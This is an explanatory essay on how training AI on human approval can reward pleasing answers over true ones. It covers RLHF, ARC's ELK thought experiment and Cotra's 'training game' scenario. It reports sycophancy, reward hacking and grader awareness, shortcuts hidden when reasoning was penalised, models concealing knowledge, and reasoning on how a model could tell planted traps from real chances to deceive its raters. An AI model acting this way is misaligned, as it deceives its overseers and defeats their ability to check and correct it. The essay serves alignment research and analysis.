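# The argument that training AI on human approval rewards pleasing answers over true ones

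## How training on human approval works, and what it can reward

A chatbot begins as a neural network trained to predict text in a very large body of writing, which makes it fluent and gives it a great deal of information. Its developers then adjust it to answer questions as an assistant should. Since 2022, one of their main tools for this has been reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

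Training on human approval is useful because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two. However, raters can only reward what looks good to them. If a rater believes something false, an answer that repeats the falsehood may be rated higher than one that corrects it, even when the model has the information to get it right. Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, have argued over how far this problem reaches. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, built a thought experiment around it in 2021, and the researcher Ajeya Cotra described a much worse scenario based on it in 2022. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) included it in a general survey of what can go wrong with the method.

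### From ratings to behaviour

RLHF has three steps, which developers usually repeat several times. They first collect comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one.

People are too slow and expensive to judge every answer that training produces, so the next step is to fit a second network, the reward model, that predicts their choices. It gives each answer a single number, its score r. To connect scores with choices, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

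P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on how far A's score is above B's. Equal scores mean an even chance, a gap of 1 means about 73%, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. A score has no meaning by itself, since adding the same amount to both scores leaves the prediction unchanged. Developers then look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.

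In the last step they train the chatbot itself, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy: a rule, π, that assigns a probability to every possible answer. Training pushes the policy towards high scores but charges it for drifting away from the starting model, π₀. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) gives the standard form, in which the policy maximises

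average score − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new answer probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model only imitates the raters' judgments, and enough optimization leads the policy to exploit the places where it gets them wrong. Casper and colleagues report that without the penalty, language models often end up producing nonsense.

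Now suppose the question is whether people use only 10% of their brains. The true answer is no, but 70% of the raters believe the answer is yes and prefer the response that agrees with them, while the other 30% prefer the true one. With enough comparisons, the best-fitting scores make the formula return 0.7. Solving σ(gap) = 0.7 gives a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favour of the false answer.

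The procedure has worked as designed up to this point, and the reward model predicts the raters' choices as well as anything could. But its training data didn't include which answer was true, and the procedure treats the 30% of raters who chose correctly as noise around the majority's view. Casper and colleagues make the same complaint about disagreements over values, where "the majority wins" when preferences differ.

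The harm this gap does depends on β. The best policy under the formula above multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), so the odds of the false answer against the true one grow by a factor of (0.7/0.3)^(1/β). If the starting model gives the true answer 90% of the time and the false one otherwise, training with β = 1 raises the false answer's share from 10% to about 21%. With β = 0.1, a much weaker penalty, the share rises to 99.8%, so training on the approval of mistaken people makes a model that was usually right almost always wrong.

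The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out some things that would favor true answers. A good correction might change a few raters' minds. A real reward model also uses one network to score answers on every topic, so if raters reward careful, well-supported answers on other topics, some of that credit may carry over. And on a great many questions the raters are right, so the same arithmetic favors the true answer. The argument can therefore be sound even if RLHF has significantly improved the truthfulness of language models overall, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, reports.

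### Three claims that need different evidence

The example supports a fairly modest conclusion, the *incentive claim*: when raters are wrong, approval-based training gives more reward to the answer they believe than to the true one. This assumes only that raters sometimes share an error, that they choose answers accordingly, and that the reward model learns their choices. The claim covers only how training assigns reward and leaves open what kind of model results.

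The *generalisation claim* is that a model trained on human judgments may learn the general rule "say what people would believe" instead of "say what is true". ARC's "human simulator", a question-answerer that reports what a person would conclude from the available evidence, is the pure case of a model following the first rule. The two rules give the same answer wherever raters are right, so most of the training data fit both. Where raters are wrong, the data favour the rule about belief. But a network could also learn to tell the truth in general and make mistakes on particular questions. Getting from the incentive claim to the generalisation claim therefore requires a further premise about which rule training tends to find and how the model extends it to new questions.

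The *motive claim* is stronger still. It is that a capable model trained this way will knowingly work for a high score, even when that conflicts with its trainers' intent. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". To do this, a model must understand something about its own training, distinguish what its trainers want from what they reward, and be disposed to pursue the reward. One can accept the incentive claim and reject the motive claim entirely. A chatbot that flatters its users is some evidence that flattery earned reward, but it could have picked up the habit without any notion of a score.

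### What better raters can and cannot fix

Casper and colleagues focus mostly on the incentive claim. They list about two dozen problems with RLHF and call each one "tractable" if developers could address it by doing RLHF better, or "fundamental" if overcoming it would require a method other than RLHF. They admit that the distinction isn't sharp and that some of their classifications are borderline.

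One of the two fundamental problems that matter most for the argument is that people cannot judge hard tasks well, even with full information and plenty of time. The survey's main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, in which people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors. Another study found that people overlook security holes in code that AI assistants help to write. People are capable of both tasks, which makes the results more worrying because the limit already appears in ordinary work. Extending this finding to systems more capable than their raters is an inference, but it relies on little more than the observation that human ability stays the same while the tasks get harder.

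People can also be misled. The reward model learns what people approve of, which is not quite the same as what is good for them, so training rewards anything that raises approval, even if it doesn't improve the answer. The survey's clearest example is confidence. Models trained with RLHF can sound sure of themselves when they are wrong, and raters may score them higher for it. Casper and colleagues count this as a fundamental problem because nobody can train human fallibility away entirely, "especially against optimization pressure from the learned policy". A rater's blind spot may do little harm when answers hit it only by chance, but training searches for whatever scores well, so it will tend to find blind spots that no one had thought to guard against.

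In one example from the survey, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using ratings from people who watched two-dimensional images of the scene. The hand learned to place itself between the viewers and the object, and the raters could not tell this from a real grasp. Casper and colleagues class the problem as tractable, since the developers could have shown the raters more of the scene. They add that people short of time or attention can have much the same difficulty even with everything in view.

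They also class pandering to raters' biases as tractable, because developers can choose and train raters better, and they list common misconceptions among the simple mistakes that better working conditions and quality checks can reduce. The example about brains is therefore fixable under their classification. They say it "remains unclear" how much RLHF causes sycophancy, which means agreeing with a person's stated or implied belief even when it is false. Models show sycophancy before any RLHF, and RLHF has not cured it and sometimes amplifies it. Later experiments have measured RLHF's contribution more closely.

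The natural reply to the incentive claim is to get better raters, which is a good but limited remedy. If a developer recruits people who know some neuroscience and the share holding the false belief falls from 70% to 30%, the gap of 0.85 favors the true answer instead. Expertise costs money, though, and developers often pay raters per item, which rewards haste. More fundamentally, the remedy works only where someone knows the answer and the developer can find that person, so it helps least with the questions on which people would most like to rely on a machine.

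A developer might instead replace the raters with another AI system, or give them one as an assistant. Casper and colleagues see promise in this but say it cannot be a complete solution, because someone must first make sure that the AI doing the rating is sound. In three experiments they cite, people disagreed with AI feedback in up to 10%, 22% and 46% of cases. We can't tell from those figures who was right, and some disagreement is desirable if the AI knows more than the raters.

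### What developers train on now

Developers' methods have changed a great deal since the 2023 survey. In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner to ChatGPT, on human-written example answers and then followed the steps described above. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, whose training centred on a different source of reward, the results of programs that check answers to mathematics problems or run tests on code. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

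Human ratings are used less as a result, but they are still used. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, recorded in mid-2026, the researcher Nathan Lambert guessed that some human preference data is still in use, but that synthetic data plays a much bigger part and reward models are no longer the key target of reinforcement learning. Timbers, a former colleague of Lambert's at the Allen Institute for AI, pointed to one of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, which kept a traditional RLHF stage after several rounds of checked tasks and gained a lot from it. He suspected that other developers had dropped such stages as much because of fashion as because of careful testing. Lambert also writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, that models trained heavily on checkable problems "still utilize large amounts of RLHF".

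The largest companies' own documents fit this picture, though they say more about which data and methods are used than about how much of each. Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the material used to train its Gemini models after the initial stage. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with both RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The AI feedback relies on a written statement of how Claude should behave. According to *Claude's new constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude uses that statement to produce many kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses.

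OpenAI also combines several reward signals. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules, and whether users like them. In April 2025, an update to its GPT-4o model added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The checks before launch had not stopped the update, partly because OpenAI gave weight to a trial in which users seemed to like the new version. Casper and colleagues had warned more generally that when approval is used both to train a model and to test it, the training and the testing tend to fail together.

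The argument plainly applies to ratings by people, but only partly to ratings by an AI using written principles. An AI rater with accurate information about the brain, and principles that put accuracy first, would mark down a false answer about the brain however many people believed it. But people write the principles and most of the text the rater learned from, and if the rater's own training rewarded agreeable answers, its ratings may reward them too.

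The claim that training rewards pleasing answers over true ones doesn't apply when answers are checked automatically, as long as the check is sound. A proof checker gives the same verdict regardless of what raters think. But no program can check medical advice, a reading of history or a judgment about a business plan in the same way, and mistaken beliefs are likely to do the most harm in these areas.

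Checks can also reward cheating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes computer-use training tasks in which the model reached a login screen but had not been given a password. Some of these tasks rewarded it for guessing. Anthropic found that about half of its computer-use tasks either rewarded cheating or allowed it, and removed them from future training runs. In a large group of coding tasks, cheating earned reward in only about 0.06% of attempts. Anthropic also found that, early in reinforcement learning, the model reasoned about how its work would be graded in most of the longer coding tasks, even though the instructions mentioned no grader. Anthropic does not think that this led to cheating in most cases. Still, it is relevant to the motive claim, which concerns a model that works for its score, whether a person or a program awards it.

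## ARC's thought experiment: true answers versus what people would believe

The generalisation claim depends on which rule a network learns when true answers and believable ones look alike in training. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for ARC, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) studied this using an imaginary building called the SmartVault. They use "latent knowledge" to mean facts a model has worked out but doesn't show in its output.

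The SmartVault holds a diamond, and an AI operates its machinery to keep thieves out. People can see the room only through a camera. The AI includes a predictor that takes what the camera shows now and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show later. People judge some of these predicted videos, another model learns to predict their judgments, and the system searches for actions whose video people would approve of. Many of the plans it finds are too complicated for anyone to follow. One plan might stop the thief, while another lets the thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and people will rate both plans the same if the videos look the same.

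But if the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because someone will put a picture in front of the lens, its internal computation must contain some trace of the picture. ARC therefore adds a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads that computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

Nobody can reliably label the hard cases, so people train the reporter on easy ones. In those cases, a weak AI runs the vault, the video clearly shows everything it does, and people are confident of the answers. The hope is that the reporter will keep answering truthfully when the plans become too complicated for people to follow. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first sight.

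The reporter is trained by supervised learning, not RLHF. People write the answers, and training adjusts the reporter to match them, without a reward model. The same worry applies to RLHF because it also learns about truth from human judgments. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an account for general readers, the trainers mark "seven years of bad luck" as the wrong answer to what happens when you break a mirror. Many such corrections could teach a chatbot to avoid falsehoods, or to avoid whatever its trainers think is false. Unlike the reporter's training, RLHF can reward a true answer worded differently from what the rater would have written, as long as the rater prefers it.

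### Two reporters that fit the same labels

To describe what the reporter might learn, ARC assumes that the predictor represents the world as a Bayes net, a diagram whose nodes stand for things that could vary, such as where the diamond is or the voltage on a wire. An arrow from one node to another means that the probabilities for the second depend on the first. Inference is the process of calculating the probabilities for the remaining nodes once some are known. ARC assumes that people understand the world through a different Bayes net.

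The *direct translator* starts from the predictor's finished inference. The predictor's net might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The human net might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The translator searches the predictor's nodes for the diamond, sets the human node to match, and uses that node to answer questions. If the diamond is gone, it outputs that the diamond is gone, whatever the camera shows.

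The *human simulator* takes only the video and the list of actions from the predictor. It works out how a person who had seen them would fill in the human net, and bases its answer on that. If the camera shows a diamond and the actions look harmless, it answers that the diamond is safe. Unlike the translator, which gives people the answer they should believe, the simulator gives them the answer they would believe anyway.

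Suppose people label 1,000 questions and get 20 wrong, always making mistakes that anyone watching the same video would make. The simulator reproduces the mistakes and matches all 1,000 labels. The translator matches 980, assuming that the predictor's information is correct, so training favours the simulator. If people make no mistakes, both reporters match all 1,000 labels, and the data gives no basis for preferring either. More data of the same kind doesn't help. With the same error rate, 10,000 labels would include 200 errors, and with no errors, both reporters would still match every label. Random slips matter less, since a simulator can't predict them either.

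When the data leave a tie, the outcome depends on the network's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some rules rather than others that fit equally well. Developers can influence this by adding a penalty for some feature of the reporter, so that training minimises

labelling errors + λ × penalty

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. With perfect labels, the translator wins if its penalty is smaller at all. With 20 errors against it, its weighted penalty must be smaller by more than 20 errors' worth.

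Christiano and colleagues regard the tie as the more fundamental obstacle because they see many ways to reduce errors. Developers could count an answer as wrong only when people are confident that it is, have an AI point out what the labellers may have missed, or recheck the few labels that most affect the result. They note that the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had put more weight on the errors. Yudkowsky's emphasis seems more relevant to today's chatbots. ARC discusses error rates as low as one in a billion, far below the rate Saunders and colleagues found when people checked summaries.

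### The builder and the breaker

ARC looks for a solution by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which the method produces a reporter that gives clearly false answers despite having the information to do better. One such situation defeats the method, even if the situation is unlikely.

The builder might start with better-informed labellers. One person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool the others, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator exploits one of them, and an observer who has thought of only a few others sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the question wrong, while the translator gets it right. The breaker replies with a more thorough simulator that makes the best possible use of human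 knowledge and checks all hundred weaknesses. It does as well as the translator in training, but it will miss an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

The builder then gives people AI assistants that do science on their behalf, so that human knowledge keeps up. ARC generously assumes that the assistants are honest and competent. The breaker objects that networks learn by gradient descent, a series of small adjustments that reduce error, and that this may acquire some knowledge with much less computation than any process that must produce explanations for people. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far less computation than training one that can also explain why. ARC wants a method that adds only a little to the computation needed to train the AI. Within that limit, the assistants may leave gaps in human knowledge, and a simulator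 of the assisted humans would have the same gaps. A developer willing to use much more computation could avoid this counterexample.

Because better labels haven't solved the problem, the builder tries penalising complexity. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator only needs to find each human concept in the predictor's net. But the translator's complexity can grow with the predictor, and the simulator's depends only on people. As the predictor goes from representing the world as molecules to atoms to physical fields, the translator needs longer instructions to work out how many people are in a room, until at some point the simulator is simpler.

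Penalizing computation does better. The simulator must reason through the human net to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. The translator may have to do more work as the predictor gets larger, but the inference it reuses may also become more valuable. To defeat this proposal, the breaker must assume that the training questions never require very hard inference from the simulator. Some problems, such as reading an encrypted message, are certainly hard enough, but the translator couldn't solve them either. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample the least conclusive so far and wrote that it "offers much more hope". They left open whether cleverly chosen questions could make honest answers require less computation.

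### What a worst case can prove

ARC asks for a method that works however the network turns out, because one that works on today's models might fail on more capable ones before anyone had time to replace it. That is a sensible standard for a safety method, but we can learn little from it about what will usually happen. Each counterexample shows that a simulator could result under assumptions chosen to produce one, not how probable those assumptions are. ARC says only that it is "not obvious" which reporter gradient descent would find. The thought experiment therefore shows that training on human judgments doesn't guarantee honesty, but not that it makes dishonesty likely.

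ARC was fairly hopeful about solving the problem. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some solution works even in the worst case, and ARC wrote that it was no longer clear there was any fundamental difficulty. One reason for optimism is John Wentworth's hypothesis that neural networks tend to form "natural abstractions", concepts that people can recognise and draw out more easily. If he is right, the translator might stay simple and the complexity counterexample might never come up in practice. ARC thought language models might mostly use human concepts but do some of their reasoning in ways that have no short explanation.

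In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for proposals that could survive the counterexamples it had listed. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. It also had a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals.

Many entrants suggested rewarding the reporter when its answers helped another AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A simulator should do badly at this because its answers leave out what the camera missed. But a reporter could pass on that information in code, by varying its wording or inventing details that nobody could check. Entrants found ways to block the simplest codes. To defeat these proposals, ARC had to add the pessimistic assumption that efficient codes would still exist.

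Another proposal was to train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, so that each honest reporter would differ only slightly from the last. ARC connects this with a common view among machine-learning researchers that a system which learns honesty early will tend to keep it. The counterexample is a predictor that develops an entirely new way of representing the world. The reporter would then need a new translation, which might be harder to learn than simulating people. No entry in the contest met ARC's challenge, but that doesn't show how often a real network would change in this way.

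### Do strong models copy their supervisors' mistakes?

OpenAI researchers turned part of this question into an experiment. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the human labellers and a large one in place of an AI that knows more than they do. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. If the large model simply learned to imitate its supervisor, it would be no more accurate than the supervisor. They compared it with a ceiling, the same large model trained on correct answers:

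share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap between a supervisor's 60% and a ceiling of 90%. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. It recovered nearly 80% when an extra training term encouraged it to trust its own confident answers over the supervisor's labels. Discouragingly for RLHF, students usually recovered only about 10% on the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

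The students did copy some mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, and when a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical study, also warns that too much training makes a strong model overfit a weak supervisor. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

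This is good evidence that training on flawed labels doesn't have to produce a model that copies the labeller's errors. It is weaker evidence about human labellers. Burns and colleagues point out that a large model may have learned little that would help it imitate a small model's errors, whereas future models will probably represent human behaviour very well. Human mistakes could therefore be much easier to copy.

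A newer approach tells the model how good its evaluator is. ARC had considered a similar idea among the prize entries, which was to label the training data by the quality of the judge and then ask for answers that would satisfy a better judge than any in the data. ARC objected that the model might behave badly when given a label it had never seen. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried the idea in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, using a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point. Accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on the evaluator's suggestibility, which the prompt stated.

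They then tested the model with a label it had never seen in training, for an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all. On average it accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. That average covers six training runs that learned to follow the label and three that stayed sycophantic. The test was also easier than ARC's problem. In training, honesty had earned more reward than agreement whenever the stated suggestibility was below 1, so the model only had to extend that pattern. The researchers could set up those rewards because they knew the correct sums.

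### Finding out what a model knows

Other researchers have tried to recover what a model knows without relying on its ordinary answers. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model gave advice suited to a woman but denied having any information about the user's gender. One of the most effective methods was to write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Methods that examined the model's internal activity also helped, but less. This suggests that researchers can sometimes find out what a model knows even when it denies knowing it. But Cywiński and colleagues told the AI that was looking for each secret what kind of thing to look for, and they could check its answers because they had planted the secrets, whereas nobody in the SmartVault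 example has the answer to check against.

A probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, bypasses what the model says, but that may not solve the problem. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports probes that rank a random true statement above a random false one 92% of the time in one model and 99% in another. The paper also cautions that the probes may detect how likely a statement sounds, especially when the statement is a plausible falsehood that people once believed. A translator and a simulator would disagree about such falsehoods, so a high score on ordinary facts doesn't show which of them a probe resembles.

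Researchers can also train a model without human labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a model search for a set of true-or-false labels that didn't contradict each other and that it could easily predict from one another. Two different answers to the same arithmetic problem, for instance, couldn't both be labeled true. Training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones in a test of common misconceptions and another of mathematical solutions. The method was 80% accurate at telling whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, compared with about 60% for people. Wen and colleagues also used it to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels, though it did worse on mathematics and coding.

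The method depends on the model already having a prominent concept that matches the task. When Wen and colleagues secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance. In ARC's problem, "what people believe" may be a prominent and fairly consistent concept too, so a search for labels that fit together could find it instead of the truth.

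Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this kind of failure. They gave a model pairs of solutions to mathematics problems and added a character who agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. They also asked for the factual accuracy of political statements that varied in leaning. Most methods picked out whichever feature was most prominent to the model, even when the prompt asked for another, so they tended to sort the political statements by leaning. One method was a version of ARC's original plan, in which a probe is trained on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger and then applied to harder questions. Combining several predictors, which ARC had recommended as a practical precaution, helped only partly. No technique was reliable when another feature was more prominent than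 truth, and the researchers already knew the answers to these questions.

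## Cotra's scenario: a model that works for its score

ARC's human simulator could say what people believe without having any aim of its own. In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Cotra imagined a model that does this on purpose. In the scenario, a company called Magma trains a neural network called Alex to do scientific research, and Alex works out how to look as good as possible to the people who reward it, whatever they actually wanted. The scenario develops the motive claim in full, and Cotra made it conditional on three assumptions.

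### Magma, Alex and three assumptions

Magma wants Alex to do anything a scientist could do at a computer. It trains Alex to predict text and video, then to imitate people at work, and finally uses reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks. Some of the reward is automatic, such as the score in a game, but human judgment is central. For instance, people reward answers they believe are true and business ideas that sound promising. Cotra calls this recipe "human feedback on diverse tasks" and chose it because it combines only methods that companies were already using.

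The "racing forward" assumption is that companies train the most powerful models they can, without pausing before those models could defeat humanity. The "scales far" assumption is that the training recipe, with bigger models and harder tasks, eventually produces an AI that can do research by itself. The "naive safety effort" assumption is that companies make the model behave well in everyday situations but take only obvious precautions against an AI takeover. Cotra thinks a takeover is more likely than not if all three hold. But Cotra only calls "scales far" plausible, without defending it, and adopts the other two "not because I believe they are true" but to find out what further precautions would have to achieve.

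Some readers doubted that the recipe could produce Alex. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one machine-learning researcher put the chance that the recipe could automate all scientific research at about zero. The researcher argued that human feedback had worked on short tasks with frequent and accurate ratings, whereas research takes a long time and people often can't tell whether a new idea is good. Others replied that a similar argument in 2017 would have ruled out much of what language models could do by 2022, and that in fields such as mathematics, checking an answer can be much easier than finding one.

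The doubters' position has become hard to defend, at least about capability. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator where Cotra now works. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when progress reaches twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who didn't take part in the investigation, reads it as showing that Anthropic has probably crossed that threshold. But developers now rely heavily on automatic checks, so this is much stronger evidence that reinforcement learning on diverse tasks scales than that human feedback does.

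The other two assumptions fit less well. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a pause in some of its work, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, though both were taking measures such as releasing models to selected partners first. The companies were being more cautious than Magma, but they were still far from giving up the race.

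### What Alex knows about its own training

Cotra uses *situational awareness* to mean a model's understanding of its own position, including that it is a model in training, what its trainers reward and how its actions affect them. This awareness comes in degrees. A dog may understand that it is less likely to get yelled at if it steals food while nobody is looking. Cotra expects Alex to be more like a college student who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect essay grades.

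Alex could understand its situation without a brilliant insight, because it reads about machine learning, receives a great deal of human feedback, and does machine-learning research itself. Its developers would also tell it that it is an AI model, because that makes it a better assistant. Keeping all this from Alex would make it much less valuable.

The term "situational awareness" doesn't imply consciousness. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann make much the same argument in academic form in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2024), and they stress that researchers can test for situational awareness by looking at behaviour. They found that an early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions on topics such as its own design and training.

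The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A researcher commenting on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* reported that "exploitative grader awareness" increases over training in recent Anthropic models.

Cotra's premise about situational awareness therefore looks sound. But a model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour, and it can exploit that suspicion only if it can tell tests from ordinary work. A model that suspected a test everywhere would never think it safe to misbehave. The 96% figure mainly weakens the evidence that developers get from good behaviour in tests, since they can no longer assume that the model believes the situation is real.

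### Why honesty can at best tie

To show how raters might reject something true, Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes around the Sun, or that species arose by natural selection, it would probably earn more reward by lying about it, or at least softening it, than by reporting it plainly. Cotra expects that Magma's staff would also mistake some truths for dangerous or immoral lies.

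So far this is the incentive claim applied to a model that is better informed than its raters. Cotra also argues that Alex would understand the pattern and play the training game, making its behaviour look as good as possible even where that went against its trainers' intent.

A model that plays the game well can still be honest wherever honesty pays, so it gives up nothing in those cases. In symbols,

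average reward from gaming − average reward from honesty = average of g(x) ≥ 0

where g(x) is the extra reward that Alex can see it would get by deceiving people in training case x, and is zero wherever honesty does at least as well. The difference disappears only if no training case offers Alex such an opportunity. Even then the two strategies tie, and the reward gives training no reason to prefer the honest one.

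The algebra assumes that Alex judges its opportunities correctly and that looking for them doesn't lower its score. A model that often misjudged them would get caught and could do worse than an honest one. The advantage of gaming may also be tiny. If one case in 1,000 offers an extra half point for a lie, gaming gains 0.0005 points per case on average. We can infer from Cotra's argument that the reward favors gaming, but we need a further assumption to conclude that training will respond to such a small difference.

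Cotra considers several reasons why it might not. Lying could be harder than telling the truth because a liar has to keep track of two stories. Alex might also learn to dislike tricks early on, when it is bad at them and easily caught, and keep that aversion, as most children who learn not to steal do. Cotra replies in the essay's *Appendices* that neither tendency is likely to survive large and consistent rewards for deceit. Alex would also have read a great deal about reinforcement learning before its own training began, so it might never resemble an impressionable child.

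Some researchers are more optimistic because gradient descent has often generalised better than theory predicted. Cotra answers that "better" has meant finding models that earn high reward, which isn't reassuring if deceiving people earns high reward. The weak-to-strong experiments by Burns and colleagues are some evidence against this answer, since their large models didn't learn the rule that best fitted the training labels.

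Cotra did describe evidence that would be persuasive. Researchers would show that a model has some ability, reward it for using that ability, and correctly predict that it will do something else. For example, they might take a model that can recognise red, reward it for approaching red objects, and predict that it will approach purple ones instead. Many such successes in different areas would suggest that people understand where gradient descent fails to find the behaviour that earns the highest reward.

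### How better raters and tests change the game

One remedy is to have Alex's answers rated by people who know more than the questioner. Alex might answer questions from people who think the Earth is flat, while raters who know it is round judge its honesty. Magma could repeat this at higher levels, with sixth-graders judging answers given to third-graders, ninth-graders judging answers given to sixth-graders, and so on. Alex might then learn to always be honest, in case someone who knows more than the questioner is judging its answers.

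Cotra thinks this would stop some kinds of deception. But Alex would know that the series has to end somewhere, and it could aim its answers at the best-informed raters Magma could hire. For the medieval Church, those would have been its leading scholars. Asking Alex to justify its answers has a similar limit. It works well in mathematics, where a proof can settle a question, but much less well in economics or policy. Medieval raters would also have been wrong about what counts as a good argument, because they would have let scripture or a papal declaration overrule other evidence.

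Magma could also use raters with different views, so that their biases partly cancel out. Cotra accepts that this might make Alex more honest by leaving it unsure whom to please. Still, Alex could pick up clues about who was likely to be judging it, and it could use flattery, which works on almost everybody.

Another remedy is adversarial training, in which Magma sets traps. It might give Alex an apparent chance to edit its own scores and punish it for taking the chance. Suppose that a real opportunity is worth 1 point and falling for a trap costs 10. If p is the probability that the opportunity is real, taking it pays on average only when

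p − 10(1 − p) > 0

which means that p must be above 10/11, or about 91%. Traps can therefore deter Alex even when it thinks that most opportunities are real. They stop working when Alex can be nearly certain. If it finds a security flaw that depends on facts about computer hardware that no human knows, it can infer that nobody planted the flaw. ARC's breaker used much the same move against well-informed labellers.

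Punishing bad behaviour after people discover it might teach Alex to stop misbehaving, or only to avoid misbehaviour that people are likely to discover. Ngo and colleagues warn that supervisors will find it hard to tell these outcomes apart, because each penalty also teaches a model which misbehaviour goes unnoticed.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) reports an accident of roughly this kind at Google. When penalising shortcuts in one training run, Google mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty didn't come from human ratings, so the case doesn't bear directly on whether approval rewards pleasing answers. It is good evidence that penalising visible signs of misbehaviour can make the misbehaviour harder to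 see. It is weaker evidence for the claim about motive, because the model may have lost the habit of writing about shortcuts without intending to hide them.

One reader of Cotra's essay thought basic precautions might be enough. Developers could label examples of bad actions and train a second copy of the model to watch for them. If the first copy has only learned to pursue whatever scored well, nothing in particular would lead the second to overlook the first's bad actions. This works only for actions that people would recognise as bad, but many of the alarming ones are. Cotra had mentioned having copies of Alex expose each other's lies, but thought such schemes would need considerable care. The disagreement is partly about how careful a company has to be before its safety effort no longer counts as naive.

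### Does training make a model want reward?

The alignment researcher Alex Turner objected to a different step, from earning reward to pursuing it. In 2022 he argued that reward strengthens the habits of thought that led to it, and is not, in general, what a trained model tries to obtain. If people reward a robot for putting trash in a can, training strengthens its tendency to notice trash and pick it up. The robot may later learn that a button delivers the reward, but its habits concern trash and give it no reason to press the button. Turner also pointed out that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing creatures that pursue it above all else.

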